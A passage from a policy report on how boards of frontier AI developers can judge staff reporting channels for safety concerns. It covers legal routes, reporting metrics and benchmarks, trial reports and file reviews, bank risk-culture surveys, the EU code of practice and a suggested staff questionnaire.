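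Critics reply that the experts may not be independent. The person who understands a test best is often the one who designed it, or works for the manager who wants to release the model. AIWI could not tell from OpenAI's policy how independent the Compliance team is of the legal department, human resources and executives. It also found no way for an employee who disagrees with the outcome to appeal to the Safety and Security Committee. It quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, that company lawyers who receive complaints must act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

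AIWI also cites the statistic that people who reported internally first account for 95% of the retaliation cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission has documented. Much of that share is to be expected, since 75% of the people behind successful cases at the commission in 2021 had also gone to their employer first. The gap between the two figures suggests a higher risk for people who report internally, but it cannot measure that risk because the figures describe different groups of people.

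Direct contact with the board may not protect an employee either. Mikita Balesni was one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two others (Koch, 2026), he had worked with OpenAI's top executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep the reasoning of AI models readable. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI gives a different reason for the dismissals, but either way the directors lost a researcher they had dealt with personally.

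Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, co-wrote both this article and the one by Sayidali and colleagues. Much of the outside criticism therefore comes from one campaigner and his colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers. Their account of OpenAI's policy is accurate where it can be checked against the text. Their suspicion about how OpenAI uses its discretion is harder to verify, because the company does not publish how many safety concerns Compliance receives or how many reach a committee.

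The two positions are compatible if experts answer a concern first and the board can then see both. Compliance already tracks each concern, so listing them with the experts' replies would take little extra work. A director does not need to judge the science to notice that the same team wrote eight of ten replies, or that four concerns about one model were still open on the day of its release. An employee who disagreed with a reply could ask for the committee's chair to read it.

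None of the laws prevents a board from adopting such rules. The most urgent rule would require any open safety concern about a model to go to the responsible committee before the company releases the model, regardless of when the next quarterly report is due. Several of the other gaps need only a sentence or two in the board's own rules.

| Route | Who can use it, and for what | What directors see | Gap | Rule a board could add |
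|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered employees, for catastrophic danger; probably all employees, for breaches of the act | Disclosures and responses, every quarter | Contractors have no right to use it, and an accused director may still see the report | Open the channel to everyone who works on the models, and forbid showing a report to anyone it accuses |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Staff of large developers, from 2027 or 2028 | Summaries, every quarter | A summary can omit what matters | Attach the original reports |
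| New York labour law and the EU directive | Employees and many contractors | Nothing by right | The board may learn of a report from a regulator | Tell the committee about every outside complaint the company learns of |
| Audit committee of a listed company | Employees, for accounting and auditing | Complaints under procedures that the committee sets | Model safety is not covered | Give a committee of outside directors the same role for safety |
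| Anthropic's breach reports | Staff, for breaches of the scaling policy | All reports, every quarter; serious confirmed ones promptly | The board member who receives a report about the officer may be an executive | Name an outside director, and send that person reports about the chief executive too |
| Anthropic's feedback on Risk Reports | Staff, for any criticism of the report | The feedback, normally after the decision | It comes too late to change the decision | Send serious objections to the board before approval |
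| OpenAI's misconduct reports | Staff and contractors | Serious cases, at the company's discretion | No separate path for accusations against executives | Send these to the chair of the audit committee |
| OpenAI's safety concerns | Staff and contractors | Cases that Compliance and its experts pass on | Directors cannot see what stopped below them | List every concern with the experts' reply, and allow an appeal |

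## Measuring whether a reporting channel works

A board could adopt all these rules and still have a channel that staff avoid, or one where reports wait months for an answer. Because of the inversion problem, the number of reports will not show either fault. The company has much better evidence of how it handles the reports it does get, because it can record each step. For each report, a log should contain the dates of arrival, first reply and closure, the finding, any action that followed, whether the sender came back with more, and how the sender fared at work over the next year. Even if only four reports arrive in a year, a director can learn from this log whether the company dealt with them quickly and fairly.

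### The international guideline

*Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) is the international guideline for reporting channels, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO confirmed the 2021 edition on July 30, 2026, so it remains current.

The guideline has three principles. Trust means that staff believe the company will take a report seriously. Impartiality means that nobody with a stake in the outcome investigates it. Protection means that the company guards the sender from harm as soon as the report arrives, without waiting for a complaint. According to Speeki, a firm that sells assessments against the guideline, a company should apply these principles in four steps:

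1. Receive the report, through at least one channel outside the sender's chain of command.
2. Assess it, by judging how urgent and severe the possible harm is, who should handle it and what risk the sender runs.
3. Address it with an impartial investigation, while protecting both the sender and the people accused.
4. Conclude the case by recording the finding, acting on it and continuing to check on the sender.

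ISO defines wrongdoing as any act or omission that can cause harm, including future harm and risks to public safety. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous, even though it breaks no law, could therefore use a channel that follows ISO's definition, but SB 53's definition might not cover the concern. ISO also counts a company's failure to take reasonable care of a whistleblower as mistreatment.

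A company should measure its reporting channel's performance, audit the channel at planned intervals, and have top management review the results and report to the board. Speeki's *Does your whistleblowing programme actually work?* lists the indicators that ISO suggests in its guideline, ISO 37002. They include the number of reports, the share of whistleblowers who later left the company and their reasons, and the proportions of reports made to managers, the internal channel and outsiders. Under the guideline, an absence of reports should also raise questions about the system. Companies cannot be certified to ISO 37002 because it is only advice, so a director who hears that the channel "follows ISO 37002" should ask who checked.

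### Deadlines for a reply

ISO asks for each step to happen "without undue delay" and lets the company set the number of days. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive is stricter, requiring a company to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Feedback means telling the sender what the company has done or plans to do about the report, and why. A company can easily measure compliance by dividing the number of reports that met a deadline by the number whose deadline has passed. OpenAI sets itself shorter deadlines, but only for reports of misconduct.

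| | EU directive | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 7 days | 2 business days | No stated time |
| News of the case | Feedback within 3 months | Update within 30 days, barring exceptional circumstances | Notice when the review ends |
| Check after closure | No fixed time | Possible after 30–45 days, for some kinds of case | None stated |

The 30-day update is not necessarily more useful than the directive's feedback, because it may contain only the news that the investigation is continuing. Under OpenAI's policy, an employee who raises a safety concern may wait indefinitely, although SB 53's monthly updates should prevent this for covered employees who use the anonymous process. In Europe, OpenAI must also meet the directive's deadlines for reports the directive covers.

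Feedback can meet these deadlines and still come after a model's release, so a frontier AI developer could add its own measure, the share of concerns about a release that received a reasoned answer before the release decision. If six concerns about a model arrived in time and four were answered before the decision, the share is 67%, and a director can ask about the other two.

The directive also requires EU member states to send the European Commission yearly statistics, if available centrally, on the number of reports authorities received, the number and outcomes of the investigations and proceedings that followed, and the estimated financial damage and sums recovered. These figures cover reports to authorities, so a board cannot use them as a benchmark for its internal channel.

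### The measures and their benchmarks

The standard benchmarks come from NAVEX, the hotline seller whose records Stubben and Welch used. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations, which together employ about 77 million people. NAVEX calculates each measure for every organisation and publishes the median.

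| Measure | Formula | NAVEX median for 2025 | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | Reports ÷ employees × 100 | 1.65 | Steady, or a change the company can explain | Near zero for years, or a sudden fall |
| Share anonymous | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | 55% | Falling while the total holds up | Rising after a dispute or dismissal |
| Time to first reply | Median days from arrival to a reply by a person | Not published | A few days | More than a week |
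| Time to closure | Median days from arrival to closure | 28 days | A few weeks, with few old cases open | Months, or nearly everything closed in a day |
| Substantiation rate | Reports confirmed in whole or part ÷ closed reports | 44%, leaving out reports with too little information | Somewhere in the middle | Close to 0% or 100% |
| Follow-up rate | Anonymous reports whose sender came back ÷ all anonymous reports | 31% | Most senders answer when asked a question | Questions go unanswered |
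| Retaliation | Reporters harmed at work within a year ÷ reporters checked | Not published | Close to zero, after checks on everyone | Any confirmed case, or no checks |
| Awareness | Staff who can name a suitable channel ÷ staff asked | Not published | Nearly all | Low among the people closest to the models |
| Concerns missed inside | Concerns raised outside that the internal log lacks ÷ all concerns raised outside | Not published | Few | Most |

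The reporting rate is the hardest of these figures to compare between companies. NAVEX found a median of 2.36 reports per 100 staff at organisations that log concerns from every source, including conversations and emails, and 1.06 at those that log only the hotline and web form. A company could therefore double its rate just by logging concerns from more sources. *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025), a framework from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, counts only reports that fall within the channel's scope, whereas NAVEX counts every contact, including questions. A company that follows the framework's definition will have a lower rate than the NAVEX benchmark even if its staff are equally willing to speak up.

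NAVEX also leaves out organisations with fewer than 10 reports a year. A company with 500 employees therefore enters the data only if it has at least 2 reports per 100 staff, which pushes up the benchmark for small companies. The middle half of all organisations ranges from 0.71 to 4.36 reports per 100 staff. In 2024 the median was 0.67 in Europe and more than twice that for organisations with headquarters in North America (NAVEX, 2025). A developer with staff in San Francisco, London and Zurich should therefore not expect the same rate in each office.

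The anonymous share also depends on what the company logs. In NAVEX's data, the median is 71% for web reports, 50% for hotline calls and 3% for everything else. If a company has ten web reports, seven of them anonymous, and starts to log ten conversations with managers, the share drops from 70% to 35% even though staff trust has not changed. A high share is not bad in itself, because a board learns more when frightened staff report anonymously than when they keep quiet.

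### Speed, findings and follow-up

Time to first reply should count only a response from a person who has read the report, because an automatic receipt makes the figure look excellent. Time to closure has a more serious flaw, because it leaves out cases that are still open. If a company receives 12 safety concerns, closes nine within ten days and leaves the three hardest open for 200 days, its median closure time is ten days at most. A director would learn much more from the age of the oldest open case.

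Closing cases faster is not always an improvement. The median closure time rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025, and NAVEX suggests that this may partly reflect more complex cases. It also warns that a case closed on the day it arrived has often just been moved to another department. At Commonwealth Bank, auditors found that managers had closed problems without fixing them, so a board should also ask how many closed cases the company later reopened.

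The substantiation rate depends on how the company classifies weak cases, because NAVEX leaves out reports with too little information to investigate. Say a company closes ten reports, confirms four, rejects four and finds two too vague. The rate is four out of eight, or 50%, by NAVEX's method. If the investigator instead calls two of the rejected reports too vague, the rate becomes four out of six, or 67%. Dividing by all ten closed reports gives 40% in both cases, so that figure is better for tracking changes over the years, but it shouldn't be compared with NAVEX's benchmark.

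A low substantiation rate can mean poor reports, weak investigators or investigators who side with management. A very high one may mean that staff report only what they can prove, which is a bad sign if the company wants early warnings. The median rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. Some of that gap probably exists because investigators find it harder to question someone they cannot identify, so a company should not treat anonymous reports as less honest.

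The substantiation rate does not work at all for many safety concerns. An investigator can establish whether a team skipped a required test, but not whether a test was long enough if experts disagree. OpenAI does not treat its review of a safety concern as a formal investigation, so there may be no finding to count. A board could instead track two figures: the share of concerns that received written reasons, and the share after which somebody changed something, such as lengthening a test or adding a safeguard. Even among confirmed reports in NAVEX's data, 13.7% led to no action in 2025, the lowest figure in five years.

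The follow-up rate is meant to show whether anonymous senders find it worthwhile to stay in contact. It rose from 26% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, still below its 2019 peak of 36%. The rate can mislead because a sender whose first message was complete has no reason to return, and a sender who returns three times to complain that no one replied counts as a success. A better measure is the share of senders who answer when the investigator asks a question.

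The median gap between an incident and the report was 8 days overall and 15 days for accounting matters. A longer gap at one company may mean that staff hesitate out of fear, or only that they have begun to report old problems.

### What happens to the person who reported

A count of retaliation claims depends on people using a channel they believe has already failed them. Retaliation claims made up 1.2% of reports in 2025, and investigators upheld 16% of them, compared with a median of 44% for all reports. This rate may be lower partly because motives are hard to prove, since a manager can nearly always give another reason for a poor review. NAVEX cautions that a low number of claims does not necessarily mean that the risk of retaliation is low.

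A company learns more if it contacts everyone who reported. OpenAI may follow up with reporters 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of case, such as harassment and retaliation, but the examples it gives do not include safety concerns. Six weeks is too soon to catch a missed promotion or a low year-end bonus. Checks after three, six and twelve months would catch more, and a company can also compare reporters' ratings, pay and departures with those of similar colleagues.

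Comparing the departure rate of people who report concerns with that of all staff rarely proves anything when few people report. If 2 of the 8 people who used the channel left within a year, compared with 10% of all staff, their departure rate is two and a half times as high. But at a 10% departure rate, two or more people in a group of eight would leave about 19% of the time by chance alone. Someone independent should therefore review the two cases instead of relying on the ratio. The company also cannot check on anonymous reporters unless they return to the system.

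Khoshabi, in *Evaluation and review*, suggests testing whether staff know about the policy and trust it, and whether confidentiality has been breached. Anyone who has seen a poster for the hotline can answer yes to "Do you know about our hotline?" Asking staff where they would report a specific problem, such as a manager cutting a model's safety tests short, is more informative. Naming the wrong channel is as much of a warning sign as giving no answer.

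### When no reports arrive

Small teams make the reporting rate almost useless over a single year. Take a safety group of 60 people at a company where staff file 1.5 reports per 100 people a year, a little below NAVEX's median. The group should produce 60 × 1.5 ÷ 100 = 0.9 reports a year. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of a year without any is:

*chance of no reports = e^(−expected reports) = e^(−0.9) ≈ 41%*

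A year with no reports is therefore quite likely even if all is well. The chance depends heavily on the benchmark reporting rate. It is 65% at 0.71 reports per 100 staff and 7% at 4.36, although both rates are at the edges of the normal range.

Still, an empty year is weak evidence of a problem. Suppose a director starts with a 25% suspicion that the channel is dead, meaning nobody in the group would ever use it. A dead channel always produces an empty year and a healthy one does so 41% of the time, so one empty year should raise the suspicion to about 45%. The director would have to wait through three empty years in a row, which a healthy channel would produce only 7% of the time, for the suspicion to reach about 83%.

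Counting reports from a wider group shows sooner whether the channel works. If the company counts all 400 people who work on its models, it should expect 6 reports a year. The chance of receiving none is then about 1 in 400, so a year without reports would be a clear warning. A partial decline would still be hard to detect, because a healthy channel with 6 expected reports would receive 3 or fewer in about 15% of years. In a company of 5,000 people, a halving would be obvious, from 75 reports to about 38. But nearly half of the reports in NAVEX's data concern workplace conduct, so the company-wide total could hold steady even if safety staff stopped reporting.

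The subject of the reports matters even more than the size of the group. Only 0.69% of the reports in NAVEX's data were about the quality or safety of a product. At that share, the group of 60 would file one such report about every 160 years. Safety staff look for faults in models all day, so their rate is surely much higher, but frontier AI developers do not publish it, and a board cannot estimate it from a benchmark of shops, hospitals and banks. Reports can also cluster when several people object to the same decision, and this makes years without reports more common than the formula suggests. To judge whether the channel works for a small safety team, a board needs evidence it can gather without waiting for reports.

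### Trial reports and file reviews

A board can test a reporting channel by sending it an invented concern. The chair of the responsible committee could ask an outsider to submit the concern through the web form, the phone line and a manager, with a sealed note of the date and content. The tester then records when a person replied, whether the reply addressed the concern, whether anyone tried to identify the sender, and whether the concern appeared in the next board paper. The invented case should accuse no real person, and the committee should end the test before investigators start interviewing colleagues. Sending an anonymous question about the policy is a simpler test that takes less of the investigators' time.

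A trial report can test how a channel handles concerns, such as whether a message sent on a Friday night gets a sensible answer by Tuesday. The tester has no career to lose, so the trial cannot show whether a frightened researcher would have sent the message. Investigators may also recognise that the report is scripted, especially since an outsider would struggle to invent a technical concern about an unreleased model that convinces the people who built it. A few successful trials support only modest claims about reliability. Even if five trials out of five succeed, the channel could still fail 45% of the time, because a channel with that failure rate would pass five trials in a row about once in 20 attempts.

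Testing a channel with invented reports can also damage trust in it, because staff who know that some reports are fake may fear that investigators will dismiss a real one as another test. Most policies, including OpenAI's, do not protect anyone who knowingly makes a false report, so the tester needs written authority from the committee. One or two tests a year are probably enough, and the company should exclude them from its statistics.

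Reviewing real files avoids most of these problems. At a company with a dozen safety reports a year, an outside reviewer can read every file. The reviewer checks whether the person who assessed the report had an interest in the outcome, whether the investigator spoke to the obvious witnesses, whether the evidence supports the finding, and whether the company took the action it promised. For a harder test, the company can remove the finding from each file and ask the reviewer to reach their own. The board should read any file where the two findings differ.

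A file review covers only recorded reports, so it misses concerns that managers talked employees out of raising. It also gives one more person access to the senders' identities, and some senders may have reported on the condition that few people would know. Speeki argues that internal auditors who review the files cannot be fully independent of the executives whom employees may accuse through the channel. Speeki sells the outside reviews it recommends, but the example of Wells Fargo, whose auditors rated the bank's controls as effective, supports its argument.

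### Concerns that surface outside

Some concerns become visible only through the press or a complaint to a regulator. AIWI collected 22 cases from AI and other large technology companies, after reviewing more than 70. Six unfolded over years and involve named people, such as Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Frances Haugen of Facebook. All six people tried internal channels before going outside. The other 16 cases are anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, six involving OpenAI and five involving xAI.

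These counts cannot be used to rank the companies' channels. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. The collection omits concerns that companies resolved internally, so readers cannot calculate what share went outside. Reporters also write more about OpenAI than about most companies, and a single case can involve many people, as when more than 30 current and former xAI workers described abusive images its chatbot produced. Some cases, such as the slow start of a data centre project, are not about safety. AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure now far outpaces public disclosure, but journalists have always relied on anonymous sources, and the six named cases came from a different and longer period.

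The cases are more useful when examined one at a time. In April 2025, insiders told reporters that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. A director who read this could have asked for every earlier entry in the company's log about the time allowed for testing. If there were none, people who knew about the problem had gone to a journalist instead of the channel. An open entry would have pointed to slow handling. An entry with a reasoned answer would have meant that the company had listened but somebody still disagreed about safety, which is not a failure of the channel.

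Repeating this for every outside story or complaint gives the last measure in the table, the share of outside concerns missing from the internal log. With only two or three a year, the share means little, and a board will not learn of every complaint to a regulator. The measure can also improve when the reporting channel has not. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages, emails and documents, to work out which employees had seen information that later leaked. Staff who know this may stop talking to reporters without becoming more willing to talk to the company. Comparing the log with the news could also help managers identify the person who spoke to the press, so whoever does it should work for the committee and match subjects, never senders.

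## Surveying staff about risk culture

Reporting logs, trial reports and press stories leave out employees who saw a problem and told nobody. Banks have tried several ways to find out what these employees know. Since the 2008 financial crisis, some banking supervisors have examined risk culture, the shared habits and incentives that determine whether staff notice, raise and act on risks.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors relied mainly on financial reports, stress tests and checks of formal controls. *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015), a handbook from the Dutch central bank, says that banks' formal governance structures were often adequate and that the problem was how boards behaved within them. In Britain, a parliamentary commission called in 2013 for a professional body for banking. Two years later the industry set up the Banking Standards Board, which became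 the Financial Services Culture Board in 2021.

### Dutch inspectors in the boardroom

The Dutch central bank began inspecting behaviour and culture in 2010. It was the first supervisor in the world to treat them as risk factors, according to VoxEU's *Supervising culture and behaviour at financial institutions*. A typical inspection of a board goes through six steps:

1. The inspectors read the institution's documents, form a hypothesis about what is wrong, and choose one strategic decision to trace, such as a merger. They then explain their plans to the management board in person.
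2. Each board member completes a written self-assessment, covering matters such as their social skills and how far they reflect on their own behaviour.
3. The inspectors interview directors and staff about the chosen decision. They ask what each person did, which may differ from that person's formal role.
4. Employees at all levels answer a survey, with statements such as "Leaders and managers behave according to the core values of the organisation".
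5. Two inspectors watch a board meeting and note who speaks, how often, and how the others treat a dissenting view.
6. Each inspector sorts the findings alone before the team compares them. Supervisors from outside the inspection then challenge the result, and the team rates the risk red, orange or green.

The inspectors accept a conclusion only if several of these methods support it. Interviews matter most. When members of one board kept using the word "respect", the inspectors asked each of them what it meant. They concluded that the directors were still being polite to one another and avoiding plain criticism, and recorded this as a risk. A survey alone would not have been enough, because the directors would probably have scored very well on a question about respect.

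By 2015 the central bank had made just over 50 assessments of banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices. More than half of the boards had serious problems, such as a dominant chief executive whom nobody challenged. The share across the whole industry was probably lower, because the central bank mostly picked institutions it was already worried about. Some of its findings led to the dismissal of board members. A consultancy praised the method, but its evaluation drew on the opinions of directors, experts and officials and did not test whether the inspected firms later lost less money.

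De Nederlandsche Bank's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reviews inspections of 19 banks since 2015, nine of them foreign. Many had improved how they prepared decisions. But about half were optimistic about their own risk culture, and the inspectors found even less critical discussion at those banks than at the others.

The programme was still running in 2025, according to De Nederlandsche Bank's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture*, and European supervisors have adopted its method for large banks. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, Steven Maijoor, the central bank's head of supervision, is wary of focusing "too much on the culture part" because behaviour also depends on governance. The work is also slow, with a team of 13 experts needing eight years to make 100 assessments, according to FINSIA, an Australian association for finance professionals.

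### The UK banks' shared survey

British banks used a method that could reach far more people. Every year from 2016 to 2022, the Financial Services Culture Board asked staff at its member firms how far they agreed with 36 statements, such as "I feel comfortable challenging a decision made by my manager". Some statements were negative, such as that people in the organisation turned a blind eye to bad behaviour, so that someone who agreed with everything would not appear content. The board also discarded the answers of anyone who strongly agreed, or strongly disagreed, with all 36. Over the seven years it received about 380,000 responses from 47 organisations, with response rates between 34% and 42%.

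The most useful results came from four extra questions that the Financial Services Culture Board asked in 2018. It found that 24% of employees had wanted to raise a concern in the past year. Of these, 63% said they had raised it, a quarter had not, and the rest preferred not to say. Only 42% of those who spoke up felt they were taken seriously. So out of every 100 employees, about 15 raised a concern, 6 of whom felt they were taken seriously, and another 6 had a concern but kept quiet. Those who kept quiet mostly thought that speaking up would count against them or change nothing.

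The board separated these last two beliefs in a way that AI companies could copy. It compared what share of silent staff expected no response with what share of those who spoke up felt heard. If silent staff expected nothing but colleagues who spoke up were satisfied, the firm mainly had to publicise what it had done. If those who spoke up were dissatisfied, the firm had to improve how it handled concerns, because better publicity would not help.

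Small changes to a survey can be mistaken for changes in culture. Robinson, Sheth and Zhang report that the share of staff with a concern rose to a third in 2019. But that year's questionnaire had added workload, performance management and colleagues' competence to the list of possible concerns, and those three were the most common. The longer list may explain most or all of the rise.

The banks taking part in the survey also changed. In 2016, 62% of staff agreed that senior leaders meant what they said, and 73% did in 2022. Some of this improvement is probably real, and the Financial Services Culture Board points to new rules that made senior managers personally accountable. But Barclays left the survey after 2019, and NatWest and Santander UK left after 2020, so the 2022 average covers a different group of banks. The Irish Banking Culture Board's *éist 2023 sector report* (2023) handled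 this problem better. Two banks had dropped out between its 2021 and 2023 surveys, so it removed their answers from the 2021 results before comparing the two years.

The UK's Financial Services Culture Board closed in 2023. It said it was solvent but relied on voluntary members and could not be sure of its income. Researchers can still use its combined results, which do not identify individual firms. In February 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 1,028 wholesale financial firms, but it asked them how many incidents of misconduct, such as bullying, they had recorded, and those figures suffer from the inversion problem (FCA's *Culture and non-financial misconduct survey findings*).

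### The Australian regulator's survey

APRA, the regulator that commissioned the inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, ran its own survey, so banks could not drop out to save a membership fee. The survey started with a pilot at 10 general insurers in March and April 2021. APRA sent about 40 questions to 11,600 people, and on average 62% responded, according to ifa's *APRA to release results of pilot risk culture survey*.

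Late that year APRA invited every employee at 18 banks, about 165,500 people, to take its risk culture survey. APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* reports response rates of 42% at the five largest banks and 59% at the others. Only 6% to 7% failed a test question meant to catch people who were clicking without reading. Later rounds brought the total to 61 institutions and more than 230,000 staff (Libatique, in *APRA boss on improving the risk culture in financial services*).

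The main finding was a gap between ranks. Three-quarters of bank executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, but legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. Executives and ordinary employees mostly agreed that the bank encouraged them to escalate risks promptly. But they differed by 8 points both on whether it felt safe to speak up and on whether people admitted mistakes. A company that asks staff only whether it encourages them to raise concerns could easily miss that difference.

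APRA warned that a survey alone is not enough to judge a bank's risk culture. A single round cannot show whether anything has improved. When APRA published the bank results in November 2022, it saw value in repeating the survey but had not decided when.

### Do survey scores predict trouble?

The UK board designed its survey on the theory that better scores would mean better results for customers and society. In 2022 Wainwright, its head of data science, tested the theory against the number of customer complaints about bank accounts and credit cards, and against the z-score, which is the number of standard deviations a bank's returns would have to fall to wipe out its capital. Banks whose staff said that colleagues respected the risk and compliance teams tended to have higher z-scores, meaning they were further from default. Banks whose staff were less afraid to raise concerns tended to have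 fewer complaints.

This evidence is weak because outcome data were available mainly for the largest firms, which left few cases, and Wainwright gives no figure for the strength of either link. The Bank of England then helped the board match the survey to better data. The first results again linked favourable answers to lower risk, but the work stopped when the board closed.

*Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, a study by Macquarie University in Australia, used a different questionnaire in 113 business units of three large banks. It found that units with a better risk culture behaved better towards risk if they also had sound risk processes. In 95% of the units, staff agreed on whether the culture was good or bad, but scores varied between units of the same bank. An AI company should therefore look at scores for each team as well as its overall average, as Edmondson's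 findings on hospital wards also suggest.

Suss, Bholat and colleagues (2021), who distrust surveys, report the largest estimate. *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness* scored 150 British banks and building societies on 20 indicators that required no questions to staff, including late or inaccurate regulatory returns, customer complaints, internal fraud and whistleblowing reports to the regulator. A culture score one standard deviation better was associated with 25% lower risk two years later. Banks two standard deviations below average had a 50% higher risk of failure. If the average bank had a 2% chance of failing, one with a culture that bad would have about a 3% chance, which is a good reason for closer supervision, though failure would still be unlikely.

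Suss and colleagues ran further statistical tests to check whether risky banks were simply attracting reckless staff, and the results support the view that culture affects risk. However, their score partly predicts risk from an earlier judgement of risk, because it includes the extra capital that supervisors require of banks they consider risky. The score also gives surveys some indirect support, because it showed that the sector's culture was neither improving nor deteriorating, as the UK board's survey had.

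Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila (2023), in *Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, found that banks with aggressively competitive cultures approved more loans, lent to weaker borrowers and lost more money. Together, the studies make it likely that culture affects losses. They are much weaker evidence that a staff survey can measure culture well enough to predict losses at one company, and none tests whether a survey would have warned of a particular scandal.

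### Why the answers can mislead

Some staff give the safe answer out of fear. Suss and colleagues add that people who have worked at one company for years may take its habits for granted and so sincerely report that nothing is wrong, a problem that anonymity cannot solve.

Rank affects the answers too. Executives in Australia gave more positive answers than ordinary staff, so a company can raise its score by promoting many people or surveying mostly managers, even if its risk culture hasn't improved. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, because people in some countries avoid the extremes of a scale and people in others are reluctant to disagree. The Irish banks compared themselves with a global benchmark for financial firms, and part of any gap may reflect these differences in how people answer surveys. An AI company with offices in San Francisco and London would do better to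 compare each office with its own past results.

If survey scores affect a manager's pay or reputation, the manager may also coach the team, for example by reminding them the day before the survey opens that a bad score would bring unwelcome attention. The UK board's check for identical answers and APRA's test question would not catch a team that read every question and chose to answer generously. The best protection is to keep survey scores out of managers' bonuses and team rankings.

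Most of these errors make a company look better than it is, so a director should take a bad result more seriously than a good one. An exception is that employees at AI companies who want to slow development might use the survey to make their case. Questions about specific events leave less room for this than questions about general confidence.

### What the EU code asks of AI companies

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) brings these bank practices to AI. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter in working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. In Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the text lists seven examples of signs of one. One is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", meaning the large-scale harms that the most capable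 models could cause. The surveys should also find that staff know the reporting channels and understand the company's safety framework.

Another example is that internal reporting channels are "actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately". Like ISO's guideline, the code thus treats an idle channel as a possible problem. The remaining examples are:

- leaders who set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework clearly
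- freedom to challenge decisions about systemic risk
- pay and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking
- yearly information about the whistleblower policy
- no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities

Because these are only examples, a company can satisfy the measure without surveying anyone. The code sets no minimum response rate and does not require companies to publish results. It also treats favourable answers as the sign of a healthy risk culture, which gives a company some reason to ask gentle questions. But signatories must keep track of how they meet the code and show the EU's AI Office if it asks, so the office could ask to see a survey's wording.

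The European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Measure 8.3, and Meta refused to sign.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared eight AI companies' safety frameworks from autumn 2025 with the code. Three Chinese companies had no public framework. Among the other five, the institute mentions a staff survey only at xAI, which said it intended to publish an employee survey about "important future developments of AI". This sounds like a poll of forecasts, which could interest outsiders but would not show xAI's directors whether staff who saw a problem felt able to report it.

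### A questionnaire for an AI company

The eight questions below are adapted from the bank surveys but are more about events. Someone who wants to give the safe answer can easily agree with a vague statement about openness, but would have to lie to deny something that happened last month. The UK board asked who had *wanted* to raise a concern, which leaves out people who saw a problem and never thought of mentioning it. The first question below is therefore about what people noticed.

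| | Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the past six months, did you notice anything about our models, tests or safeguards that could lead to serious harm? | Shows how many people saw a problem, whether or not they reported it |
| 2 | If so, did you tell someone with the power to act on it? | With question 1, gives the seen-but-not-raised rate |
| 3 | If you told someone, what happened? (Something changed; nothing changed but I got reasons; neither; too early to say) | Separates a reasoned refusal from silence, which teaches people not to bother |
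| 4 | If you told nobody, why not? (Choose any: fear, no point, did not know where to go, not sure it was a problem, thought others had raised it) | Each reason needs a different remedy |
| 5 | If I raised a safety concern, I would worry about the consequences for me. (Agree or disagree) | Measures fear among people who have not yet had a concern |
| 6 | My team has enough time and computing power for the safety tests we have promised. (Agree or disagree) | Can give warning before a test is missed, and shows whether executives and safety staff disagree |
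| 7 | In the past six months, did anyone ask you to soften, delay or leave out a safety finding? | Staff who comply with such a request seldom report it, and Wells Fargo's directors never learned of one |
| 8 | If you learned that a team had cut a safety test short, where would you take it? (Choose from a list) | Tests whether staff know the channels, as the EU code suggests |

Answers to question 5 can be roughly compared with those of UK bank staff, 26% of whom had this worry in 2021 and 23% in 2020, according to the Institute of Business Ethics' *2021 FSCB Employee Survey*. The bank question covered any concern about work, so an AI company should not read much into a gap of a few percentage points. Signatories of the EU code could add a question that tests whether staff understand the safety framework, such as which test result would stop a release. The form should end with a blank box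 where staff can write what the directors ought to know but probably don't.

Where company policy requires staff to report safety problems, an employee who admits in answer to question 1 or 2 that they said nothing is also admitting to breaking a rule. The company should promise in the invitation that it will not try to identify or discipline anyone because of an answer.

### Running the survey

A committee of outside directors should hire the firm that runs the survey, and only that committee should be able to dismiss it. Human resources and the product teams should not handle the raw answers. The UK board collected no names or email addresses and told staff that their employers would never see individual responses. Staff at AI companies also know how easily a model can search internal messages, so they should be able to answer on their own phones, on a site that the company does not run.

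Banks mostly surveyed staff once a year. Twice a year suits a company that releases several models a year, and the survey should open in the same two months every year so that a rushed launch does not distort one result but not the next. The wording should also stay the same. The UK board reworded four statements after its first year and had to warn readers not to trust comparisons with 2016.

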